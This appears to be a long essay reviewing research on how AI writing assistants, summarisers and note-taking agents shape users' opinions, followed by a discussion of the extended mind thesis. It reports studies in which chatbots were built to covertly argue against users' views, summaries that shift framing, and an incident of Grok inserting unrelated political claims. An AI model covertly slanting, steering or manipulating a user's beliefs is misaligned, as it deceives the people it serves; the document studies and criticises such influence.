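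When people consulted the chatbot, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The 80% figure somewhat overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have reached the same wrong answer unaided. The drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident (77% compared with 65%), even though about half of its answers were wrong.

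Another of the experiments tested whether incentives and feedback would make people more careful. Some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% among people without incentives or feedback. Shaw and Nave take this as evidence that surrender can be reduced but not eliminated.

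The incentives and feedback also made people better at solving puzzles on their own, which complicates that reading. Without incentives, people got 42.4% of puzzles right when they had no chatbot and 30.7% when the chatbot was wrong, a gap of about 12 points. With incentives and feedback, the figures were 64.2% and 45.5%, a gap of about 19 points. These gaps are rough estimates because each person had only one puzzle to solve without the chatbot, but there is no sign that the extra care reduced how much a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy.

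"Surrender" is also a harsh word for some of this behaviour. Current AI models solve such puzzles very reliably, so trusting them is usually reasonable. Without feedback, these participants could discover the errors only by solving the puzzles themselves. Some may have thought about a puzzle and then accepted the AI's answer because they believed it was more likely to be right than their own. Still, people who trusted AI more were considerably more likely to follow its wrong answers. Akgun and Toker had found almost no link between trust and critical thinking, but they relied on students' own reports, while Shaw and Nave recorded what people did.

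The results apply quite well to facts in Ana's notes. If her agent misreads a traffic count, she will probably repeat the wrong number confidently. The results apply less well to her opinion of the closure. People became more careful partly because a researcher revealed the puzzle's correct answer seconds later, but nobody can tell Ana each evening whether that day's entry correctly weighed her father's walk against the market crowds.

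### Eight weeks of covert argument

In the experiments so far, people wrote or reasoned about a topic for a few minutes, with the AI taking part throughout. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did this at most once per conversation, and only when there was a natural opening, such as a question about jobs.

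By the end, opinions in this group had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The percentage-point estimate is uncertain enough to be compatible with no change. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the eight weeks, then had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view. Their opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

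The covert argument often didn't reach people. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of that group's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of its members had come across it. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and showed suggested topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the group never saw a mention of basic income.

Rarity is only part of the explanation. For people who met the argument at least once, the researchers estimate a shift of 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for the argument met it more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no further. A passing remark may be too weak to persuade people. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences about basic income totaled 54 words, compared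 with 212 in the open one.

The covert group was also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that tried to strengthen covert persuasion by having its chatbot argue more often or more forcefully would therefore risk losing users.

### Why autocomplete did more

Two of these experiments used five-point scales, so their results can be set side by side, although the topics and the exact questions differed.

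| What people did | Shift towards the AI's side, in points |
|---|---|
| Wrote one essay with slanted autocomplete (Williams-Ceci and colleagues) | nearly 0.5 |
| Had one openly persuasive conversation (Velez and colleagues) | 0.49 |
| Used a covertly slanted chatbot for eight weeks (Velez and colleagues) | 0.05 |
| The same, estimated for people who met the argument | 0.09 |

A likely reason the eight-week chatbot changed people's views so little is that basic income came up only in passing while they planned a trip or asked about their finances. People in the autocomplete experiment and the open conversation spent the whole session on the disputed topic. Covertness alone can't explain the chatbot's small effect, because slanted autocomplete changed views about as much as an open attempt to persuade, though most people did not notice the slant.

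A smaller experiment by Velez and colleagues supports this explanation. In the weeks before the main test, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either favoured social media or gave a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect on opinions about basic income over the eight weeks. In this experiment the researchers set the topic, so participants did not have to come across it by chance.

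Timing probably also matters. Participants in the autocomplete studies took the survey right after writing, while many people in the eight-week study had last seen the argument days or weeks before the final survey. Among those who had a conversation suited to the topic within the last 24 hours, the shift was 0.099 standard deviations, and it was smaller with a one-week window. The researchers warn against reading this as cause and effect, because people's own behaviour determined which group they were in.

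Ana's notes are much more like the essays than like the eight weeks of chat. She opens them to think about the closure, so an agent that leaned one way on it would have a chance to influence her in every session, and she would be doing the writing herself. She is better protected on subjects she rarely writes about. If the agent also had views on basic income, it would seldom have a chance to express them in notes about a high street.

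### How long the shifts last

Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only the short-term effect of autocomplete, so it is unclear whether people still held their new opinions a month later. Studies of conversations suggest that some of the effect can last for weeks. In the social media experiment by Velez and colleagues, the effect fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations after three weeks. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports effects lasting up to 21 days after conversations about housing, immigration and economic policy. In that study, an AI that argued against people's views made them less confident in those views, but one that argued for their views did not make them more confident.

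The weekly surveys in the eight-week study showed no sign that the effect grew with repetition. That is a weak test for notes, because people in the covert group had, on average, only two or three conversations in which basic income came up. Participants in the essay experiments also didn't have to reread what they had written, whereas Ana keeps and rereads her notes. She may see an argument her agent supplied in the fourth week again in the sixth and the tenth. Each rereading could renew the effect, or it could give her a chance to notice that the argument is weak. No experiment has followed people's notes for long enough to tell.

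### Slanted on purpose

In all of the main experiments, the researchers deliberately made the AI biased or wrong, because a shift towards the AI's position is hard to detect if the AI has no clear position. There is also a real danger that someone will do the same with a commercial product. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. But the experiments measure the effects a slanted assistant can have, not how slanted ordinary assistants are.

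Bhat and colleagues argue that even an assistant meant to be neutral must offer some examples and framings over others, and that it can interrupt people's thinking in the same way. But they accept that the persuasive effect may depend on a clear slant. If an ordinary agent suggested a point for the closure on Monday and a point against it on Tuesday, the effects on Ana's opinion might largely cancel out, though she would still be writing about topics the agent chose.

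People accept much of what AI assistants write for them, even when nobody has set the assistant up to persuade them. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their opinions on public issues as bullet points, which an AI turned into paragraphs. Participants were asked to edit each paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed only 23% of them, mostly by a few words. Many of the paragraphs may have needed no changes, particularly where the writer's own bullet points had supplied the reasons. But Ana's summary also came from her own words, and she left "Ana supports the closure" in place for weeks.

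That line suggests a different kind of slant, which none of these experiments tested. An agent that works from Ana's notes may lean towards what it takes to be her view. After recording that she supports the closure, it could keep giving her reasons to support it. The finding that agreeable conversations do not make people more confident is reassuring, but those people were talking to an AI that agreed with them, whereas Ana would be writing the supporting arguments into her own notes. If self-persuasion is part of the explanation, doing so could make her more certain.

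## Can an agent steer a line of thought by sorting notes and asking questions?

The slanted writing assistants shifted people's views by suggesting arguments. An agent can also influence Ana's conclusions without arguing, through the headings and links it chooses, what it leaves out of summaries, which old notes it brings back, and which question it asks next. Because a folder name doesn't state a claim, Ana can't disagree with it as she could with an argument.

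### Ten notes, sorted twice

Suppose Ana asks her agent to sort ten short notes about market days. It might sort them by benefit and cost, or by what to do next.

| Ana's note | By benefit and cost | By what to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Street packed till 2 | Benefits | Keep |
| Café put tables in the road, sold out of lunch by one | Benefits | Keep |
| Children chalking the tarmac outside the library | Benefits | Keep |
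| I want this to work. Not sure wanting it is a reason | Benefits | Find out |
| Bakery took less than on a normal Saturday. Closure, or the rain?? | Costs | Find out |
| Rosa's regulars drive in from the villages | Costs | Fix |
| No bus from the villages after one | Costs | Fix |
| Dad couldn't have done the walk from the car park | Costs | Fix |
| Delivery van stuck at the barrier for twenty minutes | Costs | Fix |
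| Chemist says people can't pull up to collect prescriptions | Costs | Fix |

Both sortings are reasonable, and neither changes a word of the notes. Under Benefits and Costs, six notes count against the closure and four count for it, so the closure seems to do more harm than good. Under Keep, Fix and Find out, the closure looks like a success with some practical problems. Ana's obvious next step is then to write to the council about a later bus and a parking space for people like her father, so she is now asking how to close the street instead of whether to close it.

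By sorting the notes under headings, the agent also settled questions that Ana had left open. It filed the bakery's bad day under Costs, which implies that the closure caused it, although she had not ruled out the rain. It filed her father's walk under Fix, which implies that someone can fix it. Ana wrote, as a warning to herself, that she wanted the closure to work, but the agent counted this as a benefit. The score of six to four means little anyway, since two of the costs are both about how people get in from the villages.

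The agent's other choices can have similar effects. If it links the bakery note to Rosa's regulars, Ana will probably think about parking when she rereads it. If it links the note to that day's weather, she may decide to wait for a dry Saturday. A summary that includes the café but leaves out the delivery van makes the day sound smoother than it was. On the morning she drafts her speech, the agent could bring back the note about the crowds or the one about her father. It could ask "What would bring Rosa's regulars back?" or "Who can't come at all when the street is closed?" Both are fair questions, but she may have time for only one that evening.

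Researchers who analyse interviews face the same problem when they let an LLM group the material into themes. In *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis*, Ornelas, Araújo and colleagues (2025) give an example from their own interviews with software engineers. One engineer said of a manager, "She had false empathy, it wasn't genuine." GPT-4 labelled this as recognising false empathy, and the label ended up under the theme "Learning by Contrast with Negative Models", so a remark that sounds like a complaint became a lesson. That angle came from the researchers, who had told the model they were studying how people learn by watching others, and who checked its labels afterwards. An agent that knows Ana is deciding about a street closure could likewise turn a note about her father into a note about access.

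### One researcher, two assistants

*Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (Çögenli, 2026) follows this kind of influence through whole research projects. Mehmed Zahid Çögenli, a researcher at Uşak University in Türkiye, ran separate projects with Claude and ChatGPT on the same record of 843 messages, in which someone without technical training developed a mobile app with an AI assistant. In both projects, he studied how the user kept the work going despite the AI's limited memory. Both began with the same prompt, and neither assistant had access to the other's work.

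Both soon moved from asking what the AI could recall to asking whether its information was still usable, but then they diverged. Claude first divided the record into episodes. Çögenli objected that this split up the process, and Claude found that 53% of the moments when decisions became fixed fell outside its episodes. After other attempts to isolate the relevant activity also failed, the project settled on "continuity labour", the work people do to keep such a collaboration usable.

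ChatGPT started with a detailed account of individual mechanisms. Çögenli asked whether going deeper had made them lose sight of the whole, and ChatGPT proposed going through all 843 messages in order. This drew attention to events outside the conversation, such as a trademark registration, which the AI had never known about and so could not have forgotten. The focus became "project state", the changing condition of the app project that people were working on, whereas the other article was about their work.

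The study can't show that the assistants caused this difference, because each completed only one usable project. (Çögenli excluded a third project, with Gemini, because it was unclear whether Gemini had processed all the material.) Two projects with Claude might have differed just as much. Studies that Çögenli cites have found that human analysts also reach different results from the same data.

Çögenli also finished the Claude project before starting the one with ChatGPT, so ideas from the first could have carried over. The same person did the research, picked out the turning points and wrote the paper. Both turns described here began with Çögenli's objections, so a more compliant researcher might have ended up with two quite different articles.

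The comparison would also miss any influence the assistants had in common, such as their part in choosing the question. Before either project started, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini each proposed five research problems, and Çögenli took the problem for both projects from a direction on which their proposals converged.

Çögenli makes a useful distinction for Ana between continuing with an assistant's line of inquiry and accepting its conclusions. When ChatGPT suggested comparing several explanations, Çögenli was curious and told it to go on, without endorsing any of them. Ana can follow up a question in the same way. But she will have spent her evening on that question, and Perfect and Stark's experiments suggest that the more she works on an idea, the more likely she is to remember it as her own.

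### How summaries change tone and emphasis

Framing is the way a text presents its subject, for example as good or bad news. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) measured how often LLMs change the framing of product reviews and news interviews when they summarise them. Another model classified each original and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's classification differed from the original's in 26% of cases, on average across the summarising models.

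Not every change is a distortion. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, an earlier version of the paper, quote a review that starts by calling a tablet fun and useful but ends with the buyer returning it. The classifier labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, but negative seems a fair description of the review, given the return. Complete reversals were also rare. In that version, no model turned more than 4% of the product reviews from positive to negative or the other way round, and the most common change was from positive to neutral.

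In about 10% of cases, the summaries favoured the beginning of a text over later parts. This could matter to Ana, who began her Saturday entry with the crowds and ended it with her doubts. She could tell the agent to be careful, but such instructions made little difference in the tests. When Alessa and colleagues told one Llama model to be an unbiased summariser and not to alter the sentiment, the share of summaries that changed the framing fell only from 21.9% to 21.0% for interviews and rose slightly for product reviews.

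Most of these models were small and are now old, but newer models are not necessarily better at this. Alessa and colleagues told the paper's reviewers that Gemma 3, a larger, newer model, changed the framing of 42% of the interviews, compared with 22 to 26% for the models they tested first.

An audit of commercial products is more reassuring. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) tested the summary features of three web browsers on 13,777 news articles. About 31% of the politically slanted articles received more neutral summaries, and about 95% of the neutral articles received neutral ones. More than half of the articles that expressed anger received calmer summaries. Only 2.5% of the sentences in an average summary contradicted the article, although the researchers could not verify another 15% from it.

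Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) reached a less favourable result in *Frame In, Frame Out*. They tested 27 models, whose news summaries often contained more framing than summaries written by people. Both findings can be true, because Xia and colleagues compared summaries with the original articles, which may have been heavily slanted, while Pastorino and Moosavi compared them with human summaries. Political slant is also only one kind of framing.

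A calmer summary usually improves news, but it may not improve a diary. If Ana writes angrily about her father's walk, she can see from her anger how much it matters to her. A calmer summary, such as "accessibility concerns for older residents", is easier to set aside.

### What a partial selection does to readers

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested what happens when a summary selects from facts that readers can also see. They showed 2,004 adults in the United States a mock search page about raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Four of the twelve results gave benefits, four gave harms and four were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary that covered only the benefits or only the harms and added no information to the results.

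People who read a summary of the benefits rated the practice about 0.38 points more favourably on a six-point scale than people who saw no summary, and those who read a summary of the harms rated it about 0.40 points less favourably. The summary of harms also changed which policies people supported and what they said they would do, but the summary of benefits had no clear effect on either.

People spent about as long on the page with a summary as without one, so those who read the summary probably read less of the rest. The summary also repeated one side's points, which could explain part of the effect. The summary of harms was more influential at the top of the page than in the middle, but position made no clear difference for the summary of benefits. This gives some reason to think it matters which old note an agent puts at the top of Ana's screen.

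The experiment exaggerates the problem in some ways. The researchers told the AI to cover only one side, participants couldn't click on the results, and they gave their opinions straight afterwards. Summaries of benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the topic, but summaries of harms did not. Ana may therefore be easier to influence with a one-sided summary of the traffic survey, which she has barely read, than with one of a market she attended.

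UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a smaller test by Alessa's team, in which 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the reviews. But the researchers had picked examples in which the summary changed the framing drastically, so the typical effect must be smaller.

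There is less evidence about summaries that nobody has slanted or picked for their slant. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested both these and deliberately biased ones. According to *AI biases can influence people's perception of history* (2026), 1,912 people read accounts of Seattle's 1919 general strike and student protests in 1968, from either GPT-4o or Wikipedia. Daniel Karell, the senior researcher, says in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that accurate AI accounts influenced opinions even when nobody had asked the AI to persuade. He calls the effects modest but thinks they could build up in people who often ask chatbots for facts. That is possible, but Velez's eight-week experiment found no sign that covert arguments became more effective with repetition.

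### Fewer ideas, or the agent's ideas

If the agent speaks first, Ana may also consider fewer possibilities. *Beyond One User and One Model* (Wang and Kuang, 2026) argues that polished early suggestions can lead a team to settle on a narrow range of ideas. It is a position paper and does not test this claim, but it describes related experiments in which people analysed how easy products were to use. People tended to look for evidence that confirmed AI suggestions when these arrived unprompted, whereas suggestions that came after people had done their own analysis helped them check it.

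In Bhat's essay logs, people wrote more about the topics their assistant raised, but this doesn't show that they had fewer ideas. To find out whether an agent narrows someone's thinking, researchers would have to count the different possibilities in people's notes with and without one, preferably over months, which none of the studies described here did.

The evidence that an AI's values carry over into people's own ideas is also indirect. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025) reports that people who interacted with a politically partisan model were more likely to adopt opinions and make decisions that matched its bias, even when that bias opposed their own party. People who knew more about AI were only slightly less affected. But the participants were not brainstorming, and the model's bias was much plainer than Ana is likely to find in an ordinary agent. It is plausible,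 but still a conjecture, that she would come to think about the closure mainly in terms of sales if her agent kept suggesting economic questions and never asked what the street is for.

### Who builds the structure

*MeetMap* (Chen, Yap and colleagues, 2025) studied what people say when they build the structure themselves and when an AI builds it. Ten pairs held half-hour video discussions in which they had to reach a decision. An AI turned their remarks into short summaries as they talked. In one version, the pair arranged these summaries into a map of questions, ideas, pros and cons. In another, the AI drafted the map and the pair could edit it. Each pair also held a discussion with a shared document and ordinary AI summaries.

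Participants said they felt more in control when they made the map themselves, and that making it helped them understand the conversation. They also felt more ownership of the result and were less tolerant of the AI's mistakes in it. They liked the AI's map because it took little effort and gave them something structured to review later. These are impressions from only 20 people, but their comments about understanding fit the NoteCopilot experiment, in which students with finished notes scored lowest.

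Even the pairs who made their own maps worked from labelled summaries that the AI had written from their remarks. Participants tended to see these summaries as objective and used them to clear up misunderstandings. That can work well between two people, since either can object that a summary is wrong, but Ana reads her agent's summaries alone, so there is no second person to notice a mistake.

Li, Tian and Liu (2026), in *Orality*, studied something closer to private notes. They asked eight people to talk through a recent matter they needed to clarify, then organise the transcript with a chatbot. The participants kept imposing their own structures. One divided a project into past progress, current status and next steps, while another planned an event along a timeline. Some set out a structure before going into detail.

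The researchers then built a tool that turns speech into linked notes on a canvas. An AI makes the first arrangement, but users can move the notes or tell it to reorganise them. They can also press a button to get questions or see which notes conflict. In a test with twelve people, the tool helped them clarify their thoughts more than talking to ChatGPT did. This suggests that people benefit from a structure they can see and change. It doesn't show that they should build it from scratch, since the AI supplied the first version in the new tool too.

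### Questions that take her side

An agent that has recorded "Ana supports the closure" may choose questions that suit a supporter, such as "How could the council help the bakery adapt?" or "Which other towns have done this well?" These questions assume, without saying so, that the closure is a good idea. Answering them would fill Ana's notes with ways to make the closure work. By the tenth week she could have pages of these and one line about her father, and she might wrongly conclude that the case for the closure is stronger because she has written more about it.

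It is unclear whether this happens in practice. Alessa and colleagues cite earlier findings that LLMs can reinforce people's existing opinions, but they did not test this themselves. A friendly question might influence Ana more than a friendly argument because she has to supply the reasons herself. An experiment could test this by giving people with the same opinion either questions that assume it or questions that leave it open, then comparing what they write and believe.

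An agent that objected to every entry would also direct Ana's attention, and after a few weeks she might spend most of her time defending the closure. Wang and Kuang instead want systems to draw attention to outliers and alternative interpretations. Only one of Ana's entries mentions her father's walk, which makes it an outlier but doesn't make it less important than the crowds.

### Is any order neutral?

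Defenders of note agents can reply that every arrangement steers the reader. In the review discussion of Alessa's paper, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, one reviewer made a related point about summaries, arguing that if all parts of an interview were equally valid, "there would be no point in summarization". Ana's own arrangements steer her too. If she keeps her notes in date order, she will probably give the most weight to the most recent Saturday. Luhmann didn't use topic headings, but his cross-references still led him to some slips and away from others.

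This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an agent could organise notes without influencing their owner, but it doesn't show that the agent's order is as good for Ana's thinking as her own. If she sorts the notes herself, she may find that the note about her father's walk fits none of her headings and have to decide how much the walk matters. If the agent files the note, it makes that decision for her, and she may never notice there was a decision to make. Wang and Kuang raise the same worry about AI systems that are supposed to structure a team's discussion and leave the interpretation to people: "if the AI decides which debates happen, isn't it already interpreting the data?"

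Ana also knows more about the bias in her own headings than in the agent's, because she knows what she wants but can't easily tell why the agent chose Trade, Traffic and Access. If people in a hundred other towns use the same model, it may offer them similar folders, whereas their own headings would probably vary more. Whether or not such steering wrongs her, it can change her conclusion even if every note stays as she wrote it.

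Her own sorting could still be worse than the agent's. Since she hopes the closure will work, she might well have chosen Keep, Fix and Find out herself and never asked whether the street should close. In that case, the agent's plain list of benefits and drawbacks would have been less welcome but more useful.

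## Are notes kept by an AI agent part of the user's mind?

When Ana's agent files a note under Costs, it changes what she will read. According to the extended mind thesis, her notes may be part of her mind. If they are, the agent also changes what she thinks when it reworks them overnight, before she has read the changes.

### Otto and Inga

The best-known defence of the thesis is *The extended mind*, by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998). It discusses Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players often press a button to turn a shape on the screen and find out whether it will fit. This takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning the shape in the imagination takes about a second. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. They think the implant's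 work would clearly count as part of the player's thinking, and they see no reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull. Their general rule, known as the parity principle, is that when something in the world does a job we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the person's thinking.

They then extend the argument to beliefs, using two museum-goers in New York. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the exhibition too, looks up the address, and goes to 53rd Street. The argument has four steps:

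1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she called the address to mind, because her memory held it ready for use.
2. Otto's notebook guides what he does in the same way that Inga's memory guides what she does.
3. Information counts as a belief because of what it does, wherever it is.
4. So Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, and part of that belief is on the page.

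Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto already believes the museum is at the address in his notebook before he looks it up. On another explanation, he believes only that the address is in the notebook, and forms a belief about the museum when he reads it. They reply that this takes "one step too many". Nobody explains Inga's walk by saying that she believes the address is in her memory, and the notebook is as constant in Otto's life as memory is in hers. They also imagine a twin of Otto who is identical from the skin inwards but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, and only the notebook can explain why he and Otto go to different places.

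Clark and Chalmers accept that this may stretch the ordinary meaning of "belief", but they think the word would be more useful if it covered everything that plays the same role. They make no such claim about experiences, which may depend on the brain alone. A footnote says that the authors are listed in order of how strongly they believe the thesis, so Chalmers was apparently less sure of it than Clark.

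Not every piece of paper qualifies, and a guidebook that Otto consulted once would not. Clark and Chalmers list four features that make his notebook such a clear case:

- **Reliable presence:** Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- **Easy access:** he can get at the information without difficulty.
- **Automatic endorsement:** he accepts what he finds there without stopping to question it.
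- **Past endorsement:** he consciously accepted each entry at some time, and it is there because he did.

Short gaps don't matter. Otto can't consult his notebook in the shower, but Inga doesn't lose her beliefs when she falls asleep.

Clark and Chalmers are less sure about past endorsement than about their other criteria. They suggest that people may acquire beliefs without consciously accepting them, for example through subliminal perception or memory tampering. They also ask whether Otto would believe new information that someone had slipped into his notebook, but give no general answer. In 1998 this was a marginal question for the theory, but a note agent routinely adds new information to people's notes.

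### Objections to counting the notebook

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke about a pencil that thought 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark of mistaking a close connection with a thinker for being part of the thinking. A runner depends on her shoes, but they are not part of her legs, and Otto may likewise depend on his notebook without it being part of his mind.

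Clark (2006) replied that no single neuron thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 either, although neurons are parts of a brain that does. The joke also misses the argument about Otto, which relies on what the notebook does for him and not just on his contact with it. In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not Fred Adams, who co-wrote the joke) and Maher agree that the main argument for the thesis doesn't rely on contact alone. But they think it leaves open when thinking spreads across a person and a tool. They answer that the whole system has to take responsibility for what its words mean. Otto does this with his notebook, because he can cross out an entry that sends him to the wrong street. This is harder to say of Ana and her agent together, because if the agent's sentence about village drivers is wrong, only Ana will have to explain herself to the shopkeepers.

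Another objection is that notebooks are too unlike memory to be compared with it. Robert Rupert argued in 2004 that human memory has features that external stores lack. One is the generation effect, in which people remember material better if they produced it themselves. Another is interference. Someone who has learned that DUNE goes with MANOR may find it harder to learn that DUNE goes with another word, but Otto can easily write a new address under an old one. Defenders of the thesis reply that a notebook entry can count as a belief if it plays roughly the same role in guiding action. A Martian whose memory worked differently from ours could still believe that the museum is on 53rd Street. This is a good defence of calling Otto's entry a belief, but it gives psychologists little reason to study notebooks and memory as the same kind of thing.

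Popple (2026), in *The Write Kind of Memory*, adds that memory reconstructs the past and helps to regulate what people believe, which Otto's notebook doesn't do. A note agent partly does both, since it merges old entries into new pages and, under Karpathy's plan, checks them for contradictions. In these respects Ana's store is more like human memory than Otto's is, so the objection is weaker against it. But the likeness has a drawback. Inga's own experience and interests shape how her memory changes the past, whereas Ana's agent decides that the rain isn't worth keeping without having experienced it.

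Kim Sterelny accepts that people think much better with tools, but he regards most tools as scaffolding, which supports and shapes thinking without becoming part of it. He compares them to kitchen equipment. People depend on cooking to digest much of what they eat, but nobody counts a saucepan as part of the digestive system. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* describes a similar division between extended mind theorists and embedded theorists, who deny that anything in a person's surroundings is literally part of the mind.

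In *Hallucinating with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) prefers to place tools on a scale rather than draw a boundary around the mind. She uses Richard Heersmink's list of features, including how much information passes between person and tool, how long they have been linked, how far the person trusts the tool, and how closely it is tailored to them. Otto's notebook scores highly on all of these, while a metro map that a tourist uses for a few days scores much lower. Osler notes that Sterelny also treats cases like Otto's as one end of a range. A scale suits Ana's store quite well, because her Saturday entry and the agent's trade page could be at different points on it.

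Sterelny also worries that people can interfere with stores outside the head. If others can write in a shared or public store, its contents may be mistaken, dishonest or sabotaged, so a sensible user stays on guard. People don't normally treat their own memory this way. Clark and Chalmers offer a partial reply. A surgeon might tamper with Inga's brain, but that possibility doesn't mean she has no beliefs now. This seems right for Otto, who keeps his notebook in his pocket. It helps Ana less, because her agent actually rewrites her pages and the company behind it can change how it works.

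Osler retells an example by Robert Clowes in which Otto keeps his favourite places in New York in an online app. The company changes its free service, and the app starts showing him a popular top ten instead of his own list. He keeps trusting it and visits places he never chose. Suspicion might not protect him, since most students in Risko's study couldn't find the added word even after a warning.

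### Three notebooks for Otto

Suppose Otto now has three notebooks. He writes every entry in the first. He also writes the entries in the second, but an agent tidies it each night. An agent compiles the third from his calls, letters and calendar, and he rarely opens it.

| Condition | Otto writes it | An agent tidies it | An agent writes it and Otto rarely reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable presence | Met | Met | Fails, because he usually acts without it |
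| Easy access | Met | Usually met, if he can find what the agent has moved | Doubtful, because he doesn't know what to look for |
| Automatic endorsement | Met | Met, perhaps too easily | Met only if he trusts it when he does look |
| Past endorsement | Met | Fails for anything the agent changed | Fails for almost everything |

The notebook he writes himself is the original case. It can still be wrong, as his twin's was, but memory can be wrong too.

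Suppose Otto writes "Museum 53rd St. Shut Tuesdays?? Ask Inga" in his notebook, and the AI agent that tidies it changes the note to "Museum: 53rd Street. Closed on Tuesdays." He accepted the address when he wrote it, so that part is as much his belief as before. But he had only wondered whether the museum shuts on Tuesdays. On Tuesday morning he reads the new line and stays at home, because after years of writing his own entries he trusts the notebook. Of Clark and Chalmers's conditions for counting a notebook entry as a belief, the only one that clearly fails is that Otto consciously endorsed the information in the past, and they thought they might be able to drop that condition.

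If they did drop it, they would have to accept the odd result that Otto can change his mind in his sleep. Suppose the agent misreads an email overnight and changes the museum's address in his notebook to 51st Street. Otto always consults the notebook and accepts what he reads there, so the remaining conditions hold. He would then have a new belief about where the museum is without any new experience. Defenders could accept this, since a stroke or a surgeon could also change someone's beliefs overnight. But people would call that an injury, whereas the agent's edit was part of its normal work.

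However, requiring past endorsement for every belief would be too strict. Inga probably knows the colour of the museum's doors because she saw them, without ever having consciously accepted that belief. A weaker link to Otto's own experience or judgement may therefore be enough, but the agent's note that the museum closes on Tuesdays has no such link, because the agent turned Otto's question into a statement.

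The notebook the agent writes by itself more clearly fails to count as part of Otto's mind. An entry such as "Pharmacy now shuts at five" can't guide Otto if he goes to the pharmacy at half past five without checking the notebook. Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would usually fail to count for similar reasons, except perhaps for someone unusually reliant on computers. Otto could still learn a lot from this notebook, as he could from a good biography of himself, but an entry doesn't become one of his beliefs just by being there.

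The agent could get round this by telling Otto about the pharmacy as he put on his coat. The information would then reach him when it was relevant, even though he never opened the notebook. Whether the information would then be part of his mind depends partly on whether it matters who looks it up. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) discuss that question in *ChatGPT, extended*, though the possible owner of the extended mind in their case is a language model. They built Digital Andy by linking an OpenAI model to a database of 58 of Clark's publications, then asked whether the database was part of an extended system belonging to the model.

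They found two difficulties. One was that the model's training had already covered some of Clark's philosophy, so the database might have been redundant. To test whether that matters, they imagined a version of Inga who looks up the address in a notebook although she could have remembered it. They concluded that the notebook can still count as part of her mind if it guides her, but not if she looks at the entry and then ignores it. Ana's notes could therefore count when they guide her, even though she remembers a fair amount of what is in them.

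Smart and colleagues took the other difficulty more seriously. Otto decides to open his notebook, but in Digital Andy a separate app searched the database and gave the results to the model. They considered a helper, George, who looks things up for Otto, and thought Otto might still have an extended mind if George responds to his requests or anticipates what he needs to know. Digital Andy did not qualify, because every exchange began and ended with the app, which used the model as a tool just as the model used the database. They didn't all agree about how much this matters, and the published view is lead author Paul Smart's. They also point out that newer models can decide when to search, which removes the difficulty.

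When Ana asks her agent for the traffic count, she is in much the same position as Otto with George. The case is less clear when the agent brings back the note about the crowds on the morning she drafts her speech. It may be anticipating her needs, but it is also choosing which of her thoughts she sees. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's view that the human organism remains the core of extended thinking and "currently the most active element". The article challenges this view and considers systems in which people extend a machine's thinking instead. If Ana had a wiki like Karpathy's, where the agent does most of the work, she could reasonably wonder whether the agent was extending her thinking or she was extending the agent's.

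### Trust that doesn't stop to ask

Automatic endorsement is a kind of trust. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that trusting something means no longer asking whether it will do what one relies on it to do. A climber who trusts her rope doesn't wonder halfway up the cliff whether it will hold. On this account, people can trust objects as well as other people, and they do so because they can't think everything through. Trust lets them use outside things almost as they use their own hands and memory, but it also leaves them exposed, because they have stopped looking for signs of failure.

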